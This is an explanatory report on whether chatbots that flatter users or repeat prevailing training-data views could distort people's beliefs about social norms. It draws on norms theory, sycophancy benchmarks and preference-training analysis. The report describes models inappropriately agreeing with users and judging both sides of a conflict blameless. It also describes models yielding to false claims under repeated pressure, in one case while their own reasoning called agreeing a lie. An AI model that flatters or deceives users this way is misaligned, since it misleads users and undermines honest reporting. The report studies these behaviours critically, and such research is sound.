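# How chatbots that agree with users and repeat prevailing views affect beliefs about social norms

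## Social norms and how a chatbot could affect them

Social norms are informal rules of behaviour, such as tipping a waiter or returning a favour, that a group maintains without laws. People learn them from what they see others do and from what others praise or complain about. They can now also ask a chatbot, for example, whether it was rude to leave a party early, and get a confident reply in seconds. But chatbots tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, and to repeat views that were common in their training text. If users take such replies as a sign of what most people do or approve of, their beliefs about the norms around them could shift without anyone intending it.

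### Descriptive and injunctive norms

The question of whether it is normal to read a partner's messages combines two questions: how many people do it, and how many people think it is all right. Psychologists distinguish between descriptive norms, which are what people believe most others in a group do, and injunctive norms, which are what people believe most others in the group approve or disapprove of.

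What people do can differ a good deal from what they approve of. *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (Vogels and Anderson, 2020) reported a survey of 4,860 American adults from October 2019. Of those with a partner, 34% had looked through the partner's phone without the partner's knowledge, while 70% of all adults said doing so was rarely or never acceptable. About one in five of the partnered adults who thought it unacceptable had done it anyway. How common the behavior was also depended on age. Among partnered adults, 52% of those under 30 had looked, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over, so "most people do it" is true of the younger group but far from true of the older one.

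These figures measure personal opinions, not norms, which are defined here as beliefs about other people. Pew Research Center (2020) asked respondents whether they thought snooping was ever acceptable, in a question that began "Regardless of whether you would do it yourself". To measure the injunctive norm, an interviewer would have to ask what share of Americans the respondent thinks would call it acceptable. The answer would be a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. Someone can think snooping is wrong and also think that most people find it acceptable. Most experiments with chatbots have measured only personal opinion, and a change in that does not show whether or how second-order beliefs changed.

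### Why mistaken beliefs about others matter

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines social norms in terms of these beliefs. On her account, people have empirical expectations, which are beliefs that enough of the relevant group follows a rule. They also have normative expectations, which are beliefs that enough of the group thinks one ought to follow the rule and may punish those who don't. Their preference is conditional, meaning that they prefer to follow the rule if they hold these expectations but not otherwise. Empirical expectations correspond to descriptive norms, and normative expectations to injunctive norms. How many people count as "enough" varies by norm and by person.

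The conditional preference separates social norms from moral ones. "I didn't pay my dues because nobody pays" passes as an excuse, but the same reasoning would not excuse murder. The conditional preference also leads Bicchieri to predict that when someone's own view conflicts with their normative expectations, their behaviour will follow the expectations. Some older evidence is consistent with this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), Warner and DeFleur found in 1969 that the main influence on discriminatory behaviour was what people believed society wanted of them, rather than what they personally thought right.

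A false belief about others can sustain a norm. Bicchieri imagines a rule that most members of a group dislike. Each member sees the others comply, has no reason to suspect that they dislike it too, and keeps quiet. The others then observe that silence as well. This is pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. Sharing phone passcodes could be an example in some groups. Vogels and Anderson found that 75% of partnered adults had given their partner their phone passcode, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them would rather not have.

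A false belief can also dissolve a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a large band of thieves moving into an honest community. People stop expecting honesty from each other and then see no reason to be honest themselves. The thieves in this example are real, but a false rumour of thieves would do the same damage if enough people believed it, because people's preference for being honest depends on whether they expect others to be honest.

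Correcting the belief may not be enough to undo the harm. People caught in pluralistic ignorance must trust both that others privately agree with them and that those others will act on it, because the first person to break the rule will face the consequences alone if nobody follows. An accurate chatbot could help convince people that others agree, but it probably couldn't do much to assure them that others will act.

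Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood would not count a rule that nobody likes as a norm. On their account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, a significant share of the group must actually hold the relevant attitude, and a significant share must know this. The dispute matters little to the question about chatbots, because both accounts hold that a norm depends on people's beliefs about each other. On either account, the spread of mistaken beliefs about others could end a norm.

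### How people learn what others think

People infer how common a behaviour or opinion is from a sample of friends, colleagues and strangers who speak up. The sample is poor for anything done in private, such as phone-snooping. People also misread it. Bicchieri points to a common error in which we attribute our own compliance to social pressure and other people's to what they really want.

People who learn that a behaviour is common do not automatically infer that others approve of it. *Normative inference and ethical conservatism*, by Bicchieri, Čellárová and colleagues, describes a study by Bicchieri and Kuang and sets out to replicate it in Italy. In that study, participants learned either how common a behaviour was or how widely people endorsed it, and inferred the other. For good behaviour, they inferred approval from commonness more readily than commonness from approval. For bad behaviour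 the pattern was mixed, and the inference from commonness to approval was the weaker one in about 45% of cases. A chatbot that tells a guilty user "lots of people do that" may therefore affect a different belief from one that says "that's completely understandable".

Besides pluralistic ignorance, people are prone to the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share their own view. For example, a habitual snooper may suppose that nearly everyone snoops. The landlords whom Dawes described in 1972 made the opposite mistake. All of those interviewed would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a case of pluralistic ignorance. A chatbot that agreed with its users would reinforce the snooper's mistake but might help correct the landlords' mistake. Whether repeating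 the prevailing view helps or harms depends on whether that view matches what the group privately thinks.

### Informational and normative influence

Learning about a norm is different from yielding to other people. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard complained in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* that earlier researchers had used "group influence" carelessly for several different things. They distinguished informational influence, where people follow others whose behaviour seems to be evidence of what is correct, from normative influence, where people follow others to be accepted or to avoid disapproval.

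The standard illustration is the line experiment that Solomon Asch described in Scientific American's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Participants said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. The task was easy, but everyone else in the room was working for the experimenter, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 participants, each facing five confederates, and found an error rate of 33%, similar to the original. Paying participants for their decisions lowered the error rate to 25%. When the group gave opinions on political statements instead, 38% of responses conformed.

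The error rate alone can't show how much of this is normative influence and how much comes from participants doubting their eyes, which some may have done even though the right line is plain to see. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) includes several experiments in which people conformed more in public than in private, as we would expect if they feared disapproval.

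Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, separated the two kinds of influence more cleanly. Their 60 participants marked where a dot had appeared, rated their confidence, and saw a partner's estimate. On half the trials they could then revise their own answer, and on the other half they watched the partner revise. Participants believed that some partners were people and others computers, though the experimenters had simulated all of them. With every partner, less confident participants moved further towards the partner's estimate, which is informational influence. With supposed humans, but not supposed computers, participants also moved further towards the estimate of a partner who had just moved towards theirs, a kind of courtesy unrelated to accuracy.

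If this carried over to chatbots, users would have little reason to fear a chatbot's disapproval, and most of its influence would be informational. But a program that silently places dots differs greatly from one that chats and sympathises. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, draws on a research tradition called Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people apply social rules to machines without thinking about it. The study also cites work in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, while informational conformity to robots was stronger on uncertain tasks, such as judging emotions. Questions about norms are usually uncertain too.

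A larger difference between Asch's line experiment and a chatbot conversation is that Asch's participants sat in a room with the majority and didn't have to guess what it thought. A chatbot is only one voice, and it doesn't belong to the group whose norm is in question. To learn a norm from it, a user has to go from "the chatbot says X" to "most people think X", a step called the consensus inference in this report. A user can be fully persuaded that X is right without inferring that most people think so.

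### Measuring beliefs about norms

The simplest method is to ask participants for a percentage, such as how many partnered adults out of 100 have gone through their partner's phone. A researcher can then compare the answers with the survey figure of 34% to see who is wrong and by how much. Another common method is to have participants rate how appropriate an action is, which measures their own view, or how appropriate most people would find it, which measures their belief about other people's views.

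Both let participants report their own opinion as everyone's. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, addressed this by paying people to guess how others would rate an action. Their 199 participants rated actions on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", scored from −1 to 1. At the end, the experimenters picked one action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to anyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. This gave participants with unusual opinions a reason to set them aside.

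The actions came from the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide $10 with another. In one version the decider starts with all the money and can give some away. In the other each player starts with $5, and the decider can also take. An $8 to $2 split scored −0.44 when the decider reached it by giving $2 and −0.67 when the decider reached it by taking $3, although both players end up with identical sums. Krupka and Weber then modelled the value of an action *a* to the decider as

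u(*a*) = V(π(*a*)) + γN(*a*)

where π(*a*) is the money the action brings in, V is how much the decider values that money, N(*a*) is the appropriateness score and γ is how much the decider cares about norms. With this they could account for how a separate set of people actually played. Participants were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something socially appropriate instead of something inappropriate.

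The method has held up, with some problems. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, tested five variants on 751 Americans and found the same gap between giving and taking in all of them. Payment made no detectable difference. About half of the participants in the Krupka-Weber conditions misunderstood the task at first. Asking people to rate social appropriateness themselves produced the widest gap and the best predictions of behaviour, though Huffman and colleagues warn that people may distort such answers on controversial topics. It would also be a poor choice for studying chatbots, because it blends a person's own view with their view of society, and a study of norm beliefs needs to separate the two.

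Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option so that participants wouldn't settle on it just because it stood out. A chatbot's reply could cause the same problem in a chatbot experiment. If participants know that everyone in the study read the reply, they can match each other's answers by repeating it, even if they don't believe the wider public agrees.

### The claim in four steps

The claim that chatbots change beliefs about social norms is really a chain:

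1. Chatbots' answers lean systematically towards the user's own view or towards the prevailing view, meaning the position most common in the training text or among the people who rated the answers.
2. People treat those answers as evidence about what other people do, think or approve of.
3. Their beliefs about norms move as a result.
4. The movement lasts, and adds up across many users.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Answers might vary too much between conversations to lean consistently in one direction. Users might notice a lean but draw no conclusion from it. *More Isn't Always Better* cites a study whose participants treated AI as a mere search or computing tool and did not take agreement among several AIs as a sign of reliability. Someone who does treat an answer as evidence about others may still have decades of experience with people they know to weigh against it.

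A change at step 3 also doesn't prove that step 2 took place. A chatbot might first change a user's own opinion, and the user would then assume that others share the new view, which is the false consensus effect. Or it might state the norm outright. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural India chatbot designs that gave the same health advice in different framings, one of which cited what other health workers often do. That framing doesn't require users to infer a consensus, but the study measured preference and trust, not beliefs about colleagues. Wadhwa and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 89 randomised trials in which norm messages sent by text, poster or print had largely null average effects. Such trials mostly measure behaviour, so some of the messages may have changed beliefs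 without changing behaviour. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that a passing remark from a chatbot would have much effect.

Step 4 depends on whether chatbots lean towards agreeing with the user or towards the prevailing view. If they tell snoopers that snooping is common and everyone else that it is rare, the two errors may cancel out in the average, even as the two groups' beliefs about what is normal move further apart. A lean towards the prevailing view pushes everyone's beliefs in the same direction, and would show up in the average if it lasted.

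## How chatbot answers follow the user

To test whether a chatbot's answers follow the user, researchers keep the facts the same, change who is asking or what view they express, and check whether the answer changes. For example, one person might ask whether it was wrong to look through a partner's phone, and the partner might separately ask whether the other was wrong to look. If the chatbot tells the first person it was fine and the partner it was a betrayal, its answer depends on who is asking. A single agreeable reply is weak evidence of this, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, meaning replies that endorse something they should have corrected or qualified.

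### Facts, opinions and conduct

Sycophancy looks a little different depending on whether a chatbot goes along with a user's factual belief, opinion or wish for reassurance. If a user believes that traffic lights detect cars by weight, the reply can be compared with the correct answer. Whether governments should ban single-use plastics is a matter of opinion, which usually has no correct answer, so the sign of sycophancy is a reply that changes with the user's stated view. Users who ask about their own conduct, such as whether leaving a party early was rude, often state no view, but a sycophantic reply still tells them they did nothing wrong. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides sycophancy into informational, cognitive and affective types, the last meaning uncritical validation of feelings. A user could easily take "It's understandable that you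 were upset" as a judgement of someone's behaviour, although it only addresses the user's feelings.

Models resist user pressure much better when a claim is easy to check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) put eight models under three turns of pressure to accept wrong answers. They almost never gave in on well-established facts, with an upper bound on the rate of 3.9% for every model. On logic puzzles, the models adopted the user's wrong answer 6.4% of the time when a single clue ruled it out, and 48% of the time when ruling it out took 12 or 16 clues.

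Chatbots side with users more on opinions than on established facts. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, agreed with the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral model would agree 50% of the time. Questions about norms probably resemble the opinions and the long puzzles, because no single piece of evidence refutes a claim like "I wasn't rude".

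It is less clear how much of this tendency is a response to the user as a person. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the user's stance ("I think you are wrong") from the answer the user proposed, and found that for short factual questions the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect. Some apparent deference may just be models giving weight to whatever text is in the prompt. The distinction makes little difference to users, since the reply repeats their own claim either way.

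### Both sides of the same conflict

The clearest test of how chatbots judge users' conduct is *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built partly on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each story from the wrongdoer's side. Eleven models then judged both versions and could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault". On average, they judged both tellers not at fault in 48% of the pairs, with rates from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B.

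This design avoids the objection that a model which disagrees with Reddit may simply have different morals. A model with unusual morals would still blame one of the two people if it applied the same morals to both. The retelling is a weaker part of the design, because a wrongdoer's version may leave out the worst of what happened. Clearing both people would then be partly a fair response to two different stories. But real users also tell only their own side, so they would get the same leniency.

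Those tests date from 2025, and the figure for newer models may be lower. When Naveed and Fain ran the same pairs on GPT-5.4-mini, it told each side it was not at fault in 25% of them. Instructing the model to put agreement first raised that to 63%, while instructing it to put accuracy first lowered it only to 19%.

### Pressure over many turns

Users can also argue back. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who made a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. The conversation ended early if the model being tested "collapsed", meaning it asserted the false claim in its own voice as a general truth. Half of the 200 opening questions were based on a false factual claim and half on a stereotype.

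| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact columns include a few questions that the model got wrong from the start (between 2% and 8%, depending on the model). Even so, the rates in these columns are far above the 3.9% ceiling in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions and from the simulated user, which tailored each argument to the model's last reply. Tang and colleagues found that models collapsed much less often when the user's arguments were written in advance.

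When models gave in to a user, their written reasoning often still contained the right answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed at turn 12 with a user who insisted that traffic lights weigh cars, although its reasoning had described agreeing as a lie. Among models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed where the model gave in, depending on the model.

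Few people will argue with a chatbot for 25 turns about traffic lights, but they might well do so about a breakup. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with models weakening their position. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark that tries not to penalise ordinary empathy, found sycophantic failures in 26% to 64% of its test conversations across eight recent models. Of these failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a test that stops at one reply would miss nearly all of them.

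### How preference training produces agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that human raters, or a model of their ratings, prefer. Raters first compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that scores replies so that the difference between two scores predicts which one a rater would choose. In the standard version, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

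P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Finally, developers train the chatbot to earn high scores without straying too far from how it behaved before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome of that trade-off, which for a prompt *x* and a reply *y* is

new probability(*y* | *x*) = old probability(*y* | *x*) × exp(r(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*)

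Here β sets how strongly the training penalises moving away from the starting model, and Z(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a smaller β, the scores can change the model more. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

In a made-up example, the untrained model agrees with the user 30% of the time on a given prompt and corrects the user 70% of the time. Raters mildly prefer the agreeing reply, choosing it in 60% of comparisons, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the agreeing reply's weight by exp(0.41/0.25), or about 5.1, raising it from 0.30 to 1.52. The correcting reply's weight stays at 0.70, so the probability of agreement becomes 1.52/2.22, or 68%. With β = 0.1, it would be 96%.

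The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would bring it to about 5%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that strongly favors its own answer barely shifts, which fits the finding that models tend to keep their answers on well-established facts. Training can shift a model much more on a question of manners, where both replies are plausible from the start.

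The least well supported part of this explanation is the claim that raters prefer agreement. Cheng and colleagues found a slight preference for it in three preference datasets, where 38% of the preferred replies to advice questions validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one in three datasets. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the gap was often largest where the user was right.

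When users made plainly wrong claims about morals and relationships, preferences differed across the datasets. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF workers by 3.4, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. These results don't show that people in general prefer agreement, though that description fits voters on at least one large public platform fairly well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when the users in a dataset are mostly right, raters could have good reasons to favour agreement, but a model trained on their ratings could still learn to agree with users in general.

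A small preference can be enough, as the example shows. To check the middle link, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the top-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and rarer on the rest. The same procedure can therefore train a model to stop agreeing when the scores favour correction.

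Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model on ratings from another language model rather than from people, using grading instructions built around values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Emphasising such values instead of their opposites raised inappropriate agreement by only about 3 points, even though the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports a larger effect from training models to sound warm. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals. Part of that increase was general inaccuracy, since their error rate was also about 7 points higher on questions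 with no belief or emotion attached.

### What users prefer

Votes between two replies may not show how people feel about a whole conversation. Naveed and Fain had 200 Americans discuss three policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini. Each participant got one of four versions: the default, one told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one or a strongly sycophantic one. Participants rated the accuracy-first version worst. On five-point scales, they gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the default. The default did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version, perhaps because it already agreed so much that more flattery made little difference. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, likewise found that agreement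 made people more eager to keep using a model.

The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its content, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its disagreement, and the ratings don't prove that people want to be misled. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference between the versions in how often participants changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% of those with the default. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's feedback, and the final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used. Still, a company that trained its chatbot on satisfaction scores like these would have a reason to keep it agreeable.

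### Memory and user profiles

Asking neutrally works less well to avoid sycophancy when the chatbot already has information about the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students, about 90 queries each. They asked five models about ten everyday conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking, and counted the replies that suggested that person had done nothing wrong.

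Without chat history, the models cleared the user of blame in 30% to 73% of replies. Adding a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from earlier chats, raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Some of the rise did not depend on who the user was, because unrelated filler conversations also made two of the models more agreeable. Political explanations, by contrast, moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views correctly from the history.

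Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect with invented users. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and on how it receives the memory, but two people who type the same neutral question can get different answers without seeing why.

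### What a "yes" reveals about other people

If a chatbot says "yes" to everyone who asks whether most people would approve of what they did, they learn nothing from the answer about other people's views. A "yes" is informative only if the chatbot is less likely to say it when most people would disapprove.

Real chatbots fall somewhere in between. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that gives a sycophantic reply with some fixed probability and an impartial one otherwise, and a user who takes every reply as impartial. To apply this to norms, suppose half of the replies are an automatic "yes" and the other half report the majority's view correctly 80% of the time. The user initially thinks it equally likely that most people approve or disapprove. The chatbot says "yes" 90% of the time if most people approve and 60% of the time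 if they don't, so a "yes" should raise the user's probability that most people approve from 50% to 60%. A user who believes the chatbot is impartial will raise it to 80%.

A "no" should lower the estimate to 20%, just as it would from an impartial source, because this chatbot never says "no" to please anyone. A second, independent "yes" makes the trusting user's error worse. That user will be 94% sure that most people approve, when the two replies together justify only 69%.

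## How chatbot answers follow the prevailing view

If a user asks a neutral question in a new conversation with memory switched off, the chatbot has no user opinion to agree with. Its answer will still favour some view, usually the one that was most common in its training data.

A view that prevails among people who write on the web can be rare among the raters who compare replies for AI companies, or among the adults of a particular country. So what a chatbot's answer tells the user about other people depends on whose view it repeats. For example, Dolan (2026) reported in *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* that models such as GPT-4 are far more optimistic than people about the creation of human-level AI. That optimism may be the majority view among people who write about AI online, but a user who took it for the public's view would be wrong.

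### Training text

The early studies of whose opinions models reflect date from 2023. For one of them, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew Research Center asked Americans between 2017 and 2021. It includes the answers of 60 demographic groups, so researchers can check which group a model's answers resemble most. The results are dated because they describe models that companies have long since replaced. More recently, researchers have studied where the resemblance comes from.

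In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models and classified them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the raw web text, an average of 5.4% of documents took a political side, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In two smaller datasets that developers used to turn one of the raw models into a chatbot, the ratios were 4.5 to 1 and 6.3 to 1.

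The documents' stances on eight policy issues also correlated strongly with the models' stances (0.88 on average). Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that changing the text would change the model. But one of the models, OLMo 3, already leaned the same way before the later training, so the web text is a likely source of that leaning.

The most common view in a chatbot's training data may simply be the view of whoever publishes the most. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a pro-Russian network of websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into the training data of language models rather than to win human readers. State media also makes up a large part of the web in some smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that its share was as high as 17.8%, in Uyghur. A chatbot that repeats what is common in such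 text may therefore give a government's view rather than that of most Uyghur speakers.

### Raters and lost spread

After training a model on web text, developers train it on example conversations and then apply preference training, which draws on raters' judgments. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that the example conversations set most of a model's stances and that standard preference training did little to change them, which suggests that raters' views have limited influence on which way the finished chatbot leans. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced some of the biases in reward models, which stand in for raters, to the models that developers had built them from rather than to the raters.

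Preference training can still make the answers more one-sided. Suppose 70% of people hold a view and 30% reject it. Someone who asked ten people at random would usually hear the view from about seven of them, and from all ten less than 3% of the time. A chatbot that always states the majority view gives every user the same answer, which matches what most people think but leaves out the other 30%. It could avoid this by adding that about three in ten people disagree.

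In theory, preference training produces a partial version of the same loss. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives what happens when raters disagree. If a share p of them prefers one of two answers, and the starting model has no lean of its own, the trained model gives that answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Here k is 1/β, where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With k = 1, the model's answers would split 70 to 30, as the raters do. With k = 3, the majority's term is 0.7³ = 0.343 and the minority's is 0.3³ = 0.027, so the model gives the majority answer about 93% of the time. The paper warns of values of k of 10 or even 100. At k = 100, a view held by 51% of raters would make up 98% of the answers. An older analysis, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024),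 showed that a starting model with a very lopsided preference can end up discarding minority opinions completely, which it called preference collapse.

Experiments have found a milder effect. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on the answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to OpinionQA questions on which the groups' majority answers differed. They varied each group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were on average about 12 percentage points further from an even split than the training mixture was, out of a possible 25. An exponent of about 2 in the formula would give the same average.

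On questions the training had not covered, the models still leaned the same way, but usually less strongly than the mixture. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers came close to the mixture. Lost spread may therefore be less of a problem in chatbots that reason first, though they would still favour the larger group.

### Company rules

Companies also decide what a model learns from and how it should handle controversial subjects. For example, TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training text. Governments try to influence these decisions too. Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that Donald Trump had signed an executive order saying chatbots must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and that some Democrats feared the order would tilt chatbots to the right.

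A Washington Post test presented in Schaul's article found clear political leanings in many models. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both left-leaning and right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues found very similar political stances in web datasets with little overlap, so a difference like this probably comes partly from what companies do after collecting the text.

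A chatbot can give left-leaning answers without having a political preference. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with the scientific consensus, so a chatbot that follows the evidence will look left-leaning on those questions.

Rules that require balance can also mislead users. Gemini was the only model in the test to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory. If a chatbot gives one argument for each side of a question on which the public splits 90 to 10, a user may think opinion is evenly divided, which is the opposite of the mistake caused by answers that show too little of the range of opinion.

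### Everyday norms in the United States

Chatbots can describe the prevailing view on ordinary manners very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey in which 555 Americans rated how appropriate it is to do 37 things, such as belching, praying aloud or taking a selfie, in 15 places, such as a bus, a church or a job interview. Each person rated 50 of the combinations on a scale from 0 to 9. Strimling and colleagues asked four models to estimate the average American rating of every combination, and measured how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings were from the actual averages.

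| Model | Average error (points on the 0–9 scale) | Share of people it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The models' estimates accounted for between 82% and 91% of the variation in the average ratings. People could answer only in whole numbers. Rounding GPT-4.5's estimates to whole numbers barely reduced their accuracy, and the model was still more accurate than 553 of the 555 people.

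The comparison favors the models because they were predicting the average rating, while the people were giving their own. Someone who knows that others frown on kissing at the movies, but doesn't mind it personally, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues admit the mismatch, but argue that people rating appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared standard is.

A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed the problem by having both 320 people and six models estimate the averages. The models still clearly beat the average person, because people often gave extreme ratings even when estimating an average. This is the strongest case that a chatbot can be a good guide to a norm. A foreign visitor who wants to know whether Americans mind people singing on the bus would probably do better to ask a chatbot than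 one passer-by.

Asking a second chatbot would add less information than asking a second person, because models make similar mistakes. When one of the four models in the first study rated a situation too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. All four rated kissing at the movies as much more acceptable than Americans did (6.1 to 7.5, against Americans' average of 4.6) and mumbling at the movies as much less acceptable (1.0 to 1.9, against 4.0). Three of the four rated reading in church too low.

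Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books may show romance in cinemas more often than it happens, that mumbling is the considerate way to talk during a film, and that people probably took "reading in church" to include hymns and prayers. These explanations are guesses, but they fit a model that learned about cinemas and churches only from text.

Even a perfect estimate of the average would not show how much people disagree. An average of 4.6 for kissing at the movies could mean that most people are lukewarm about it, or that half object and half see no problem. Strimling and colleagues also asked the models directly for the American average, whereas a user who asks "was I rude?" may get reassurance instead of the accurate estimate the same model could have given.

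### Norms elsewhere

Members of the same research group found that models performed much worse when tested beyond the United States. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared estimates from GPT-5 and three newer models with ratings of 150 everyday situations by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. They also gave a poor indication of which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, since the correlation between estimated and surveyed ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33 for the average situation. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ over behaviour they find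 vulgar.

Asking the models in the local language helped only a little. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between their answers, whether asked in English or Arabic. The survey samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of participants were students, but this is unlikely to explain the models' weak results, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students improved its accuracy very little.

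When Eriksson and colleagues asked about norms without naming a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave answers second closest to its US estimates. But the models' answers were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey. Americans' answers ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies, depending on the model. A user in Jakarta who asks whether something is rude, without saying where, may therefore get an answer that fits neither Indonesia nor the United States particularly well.

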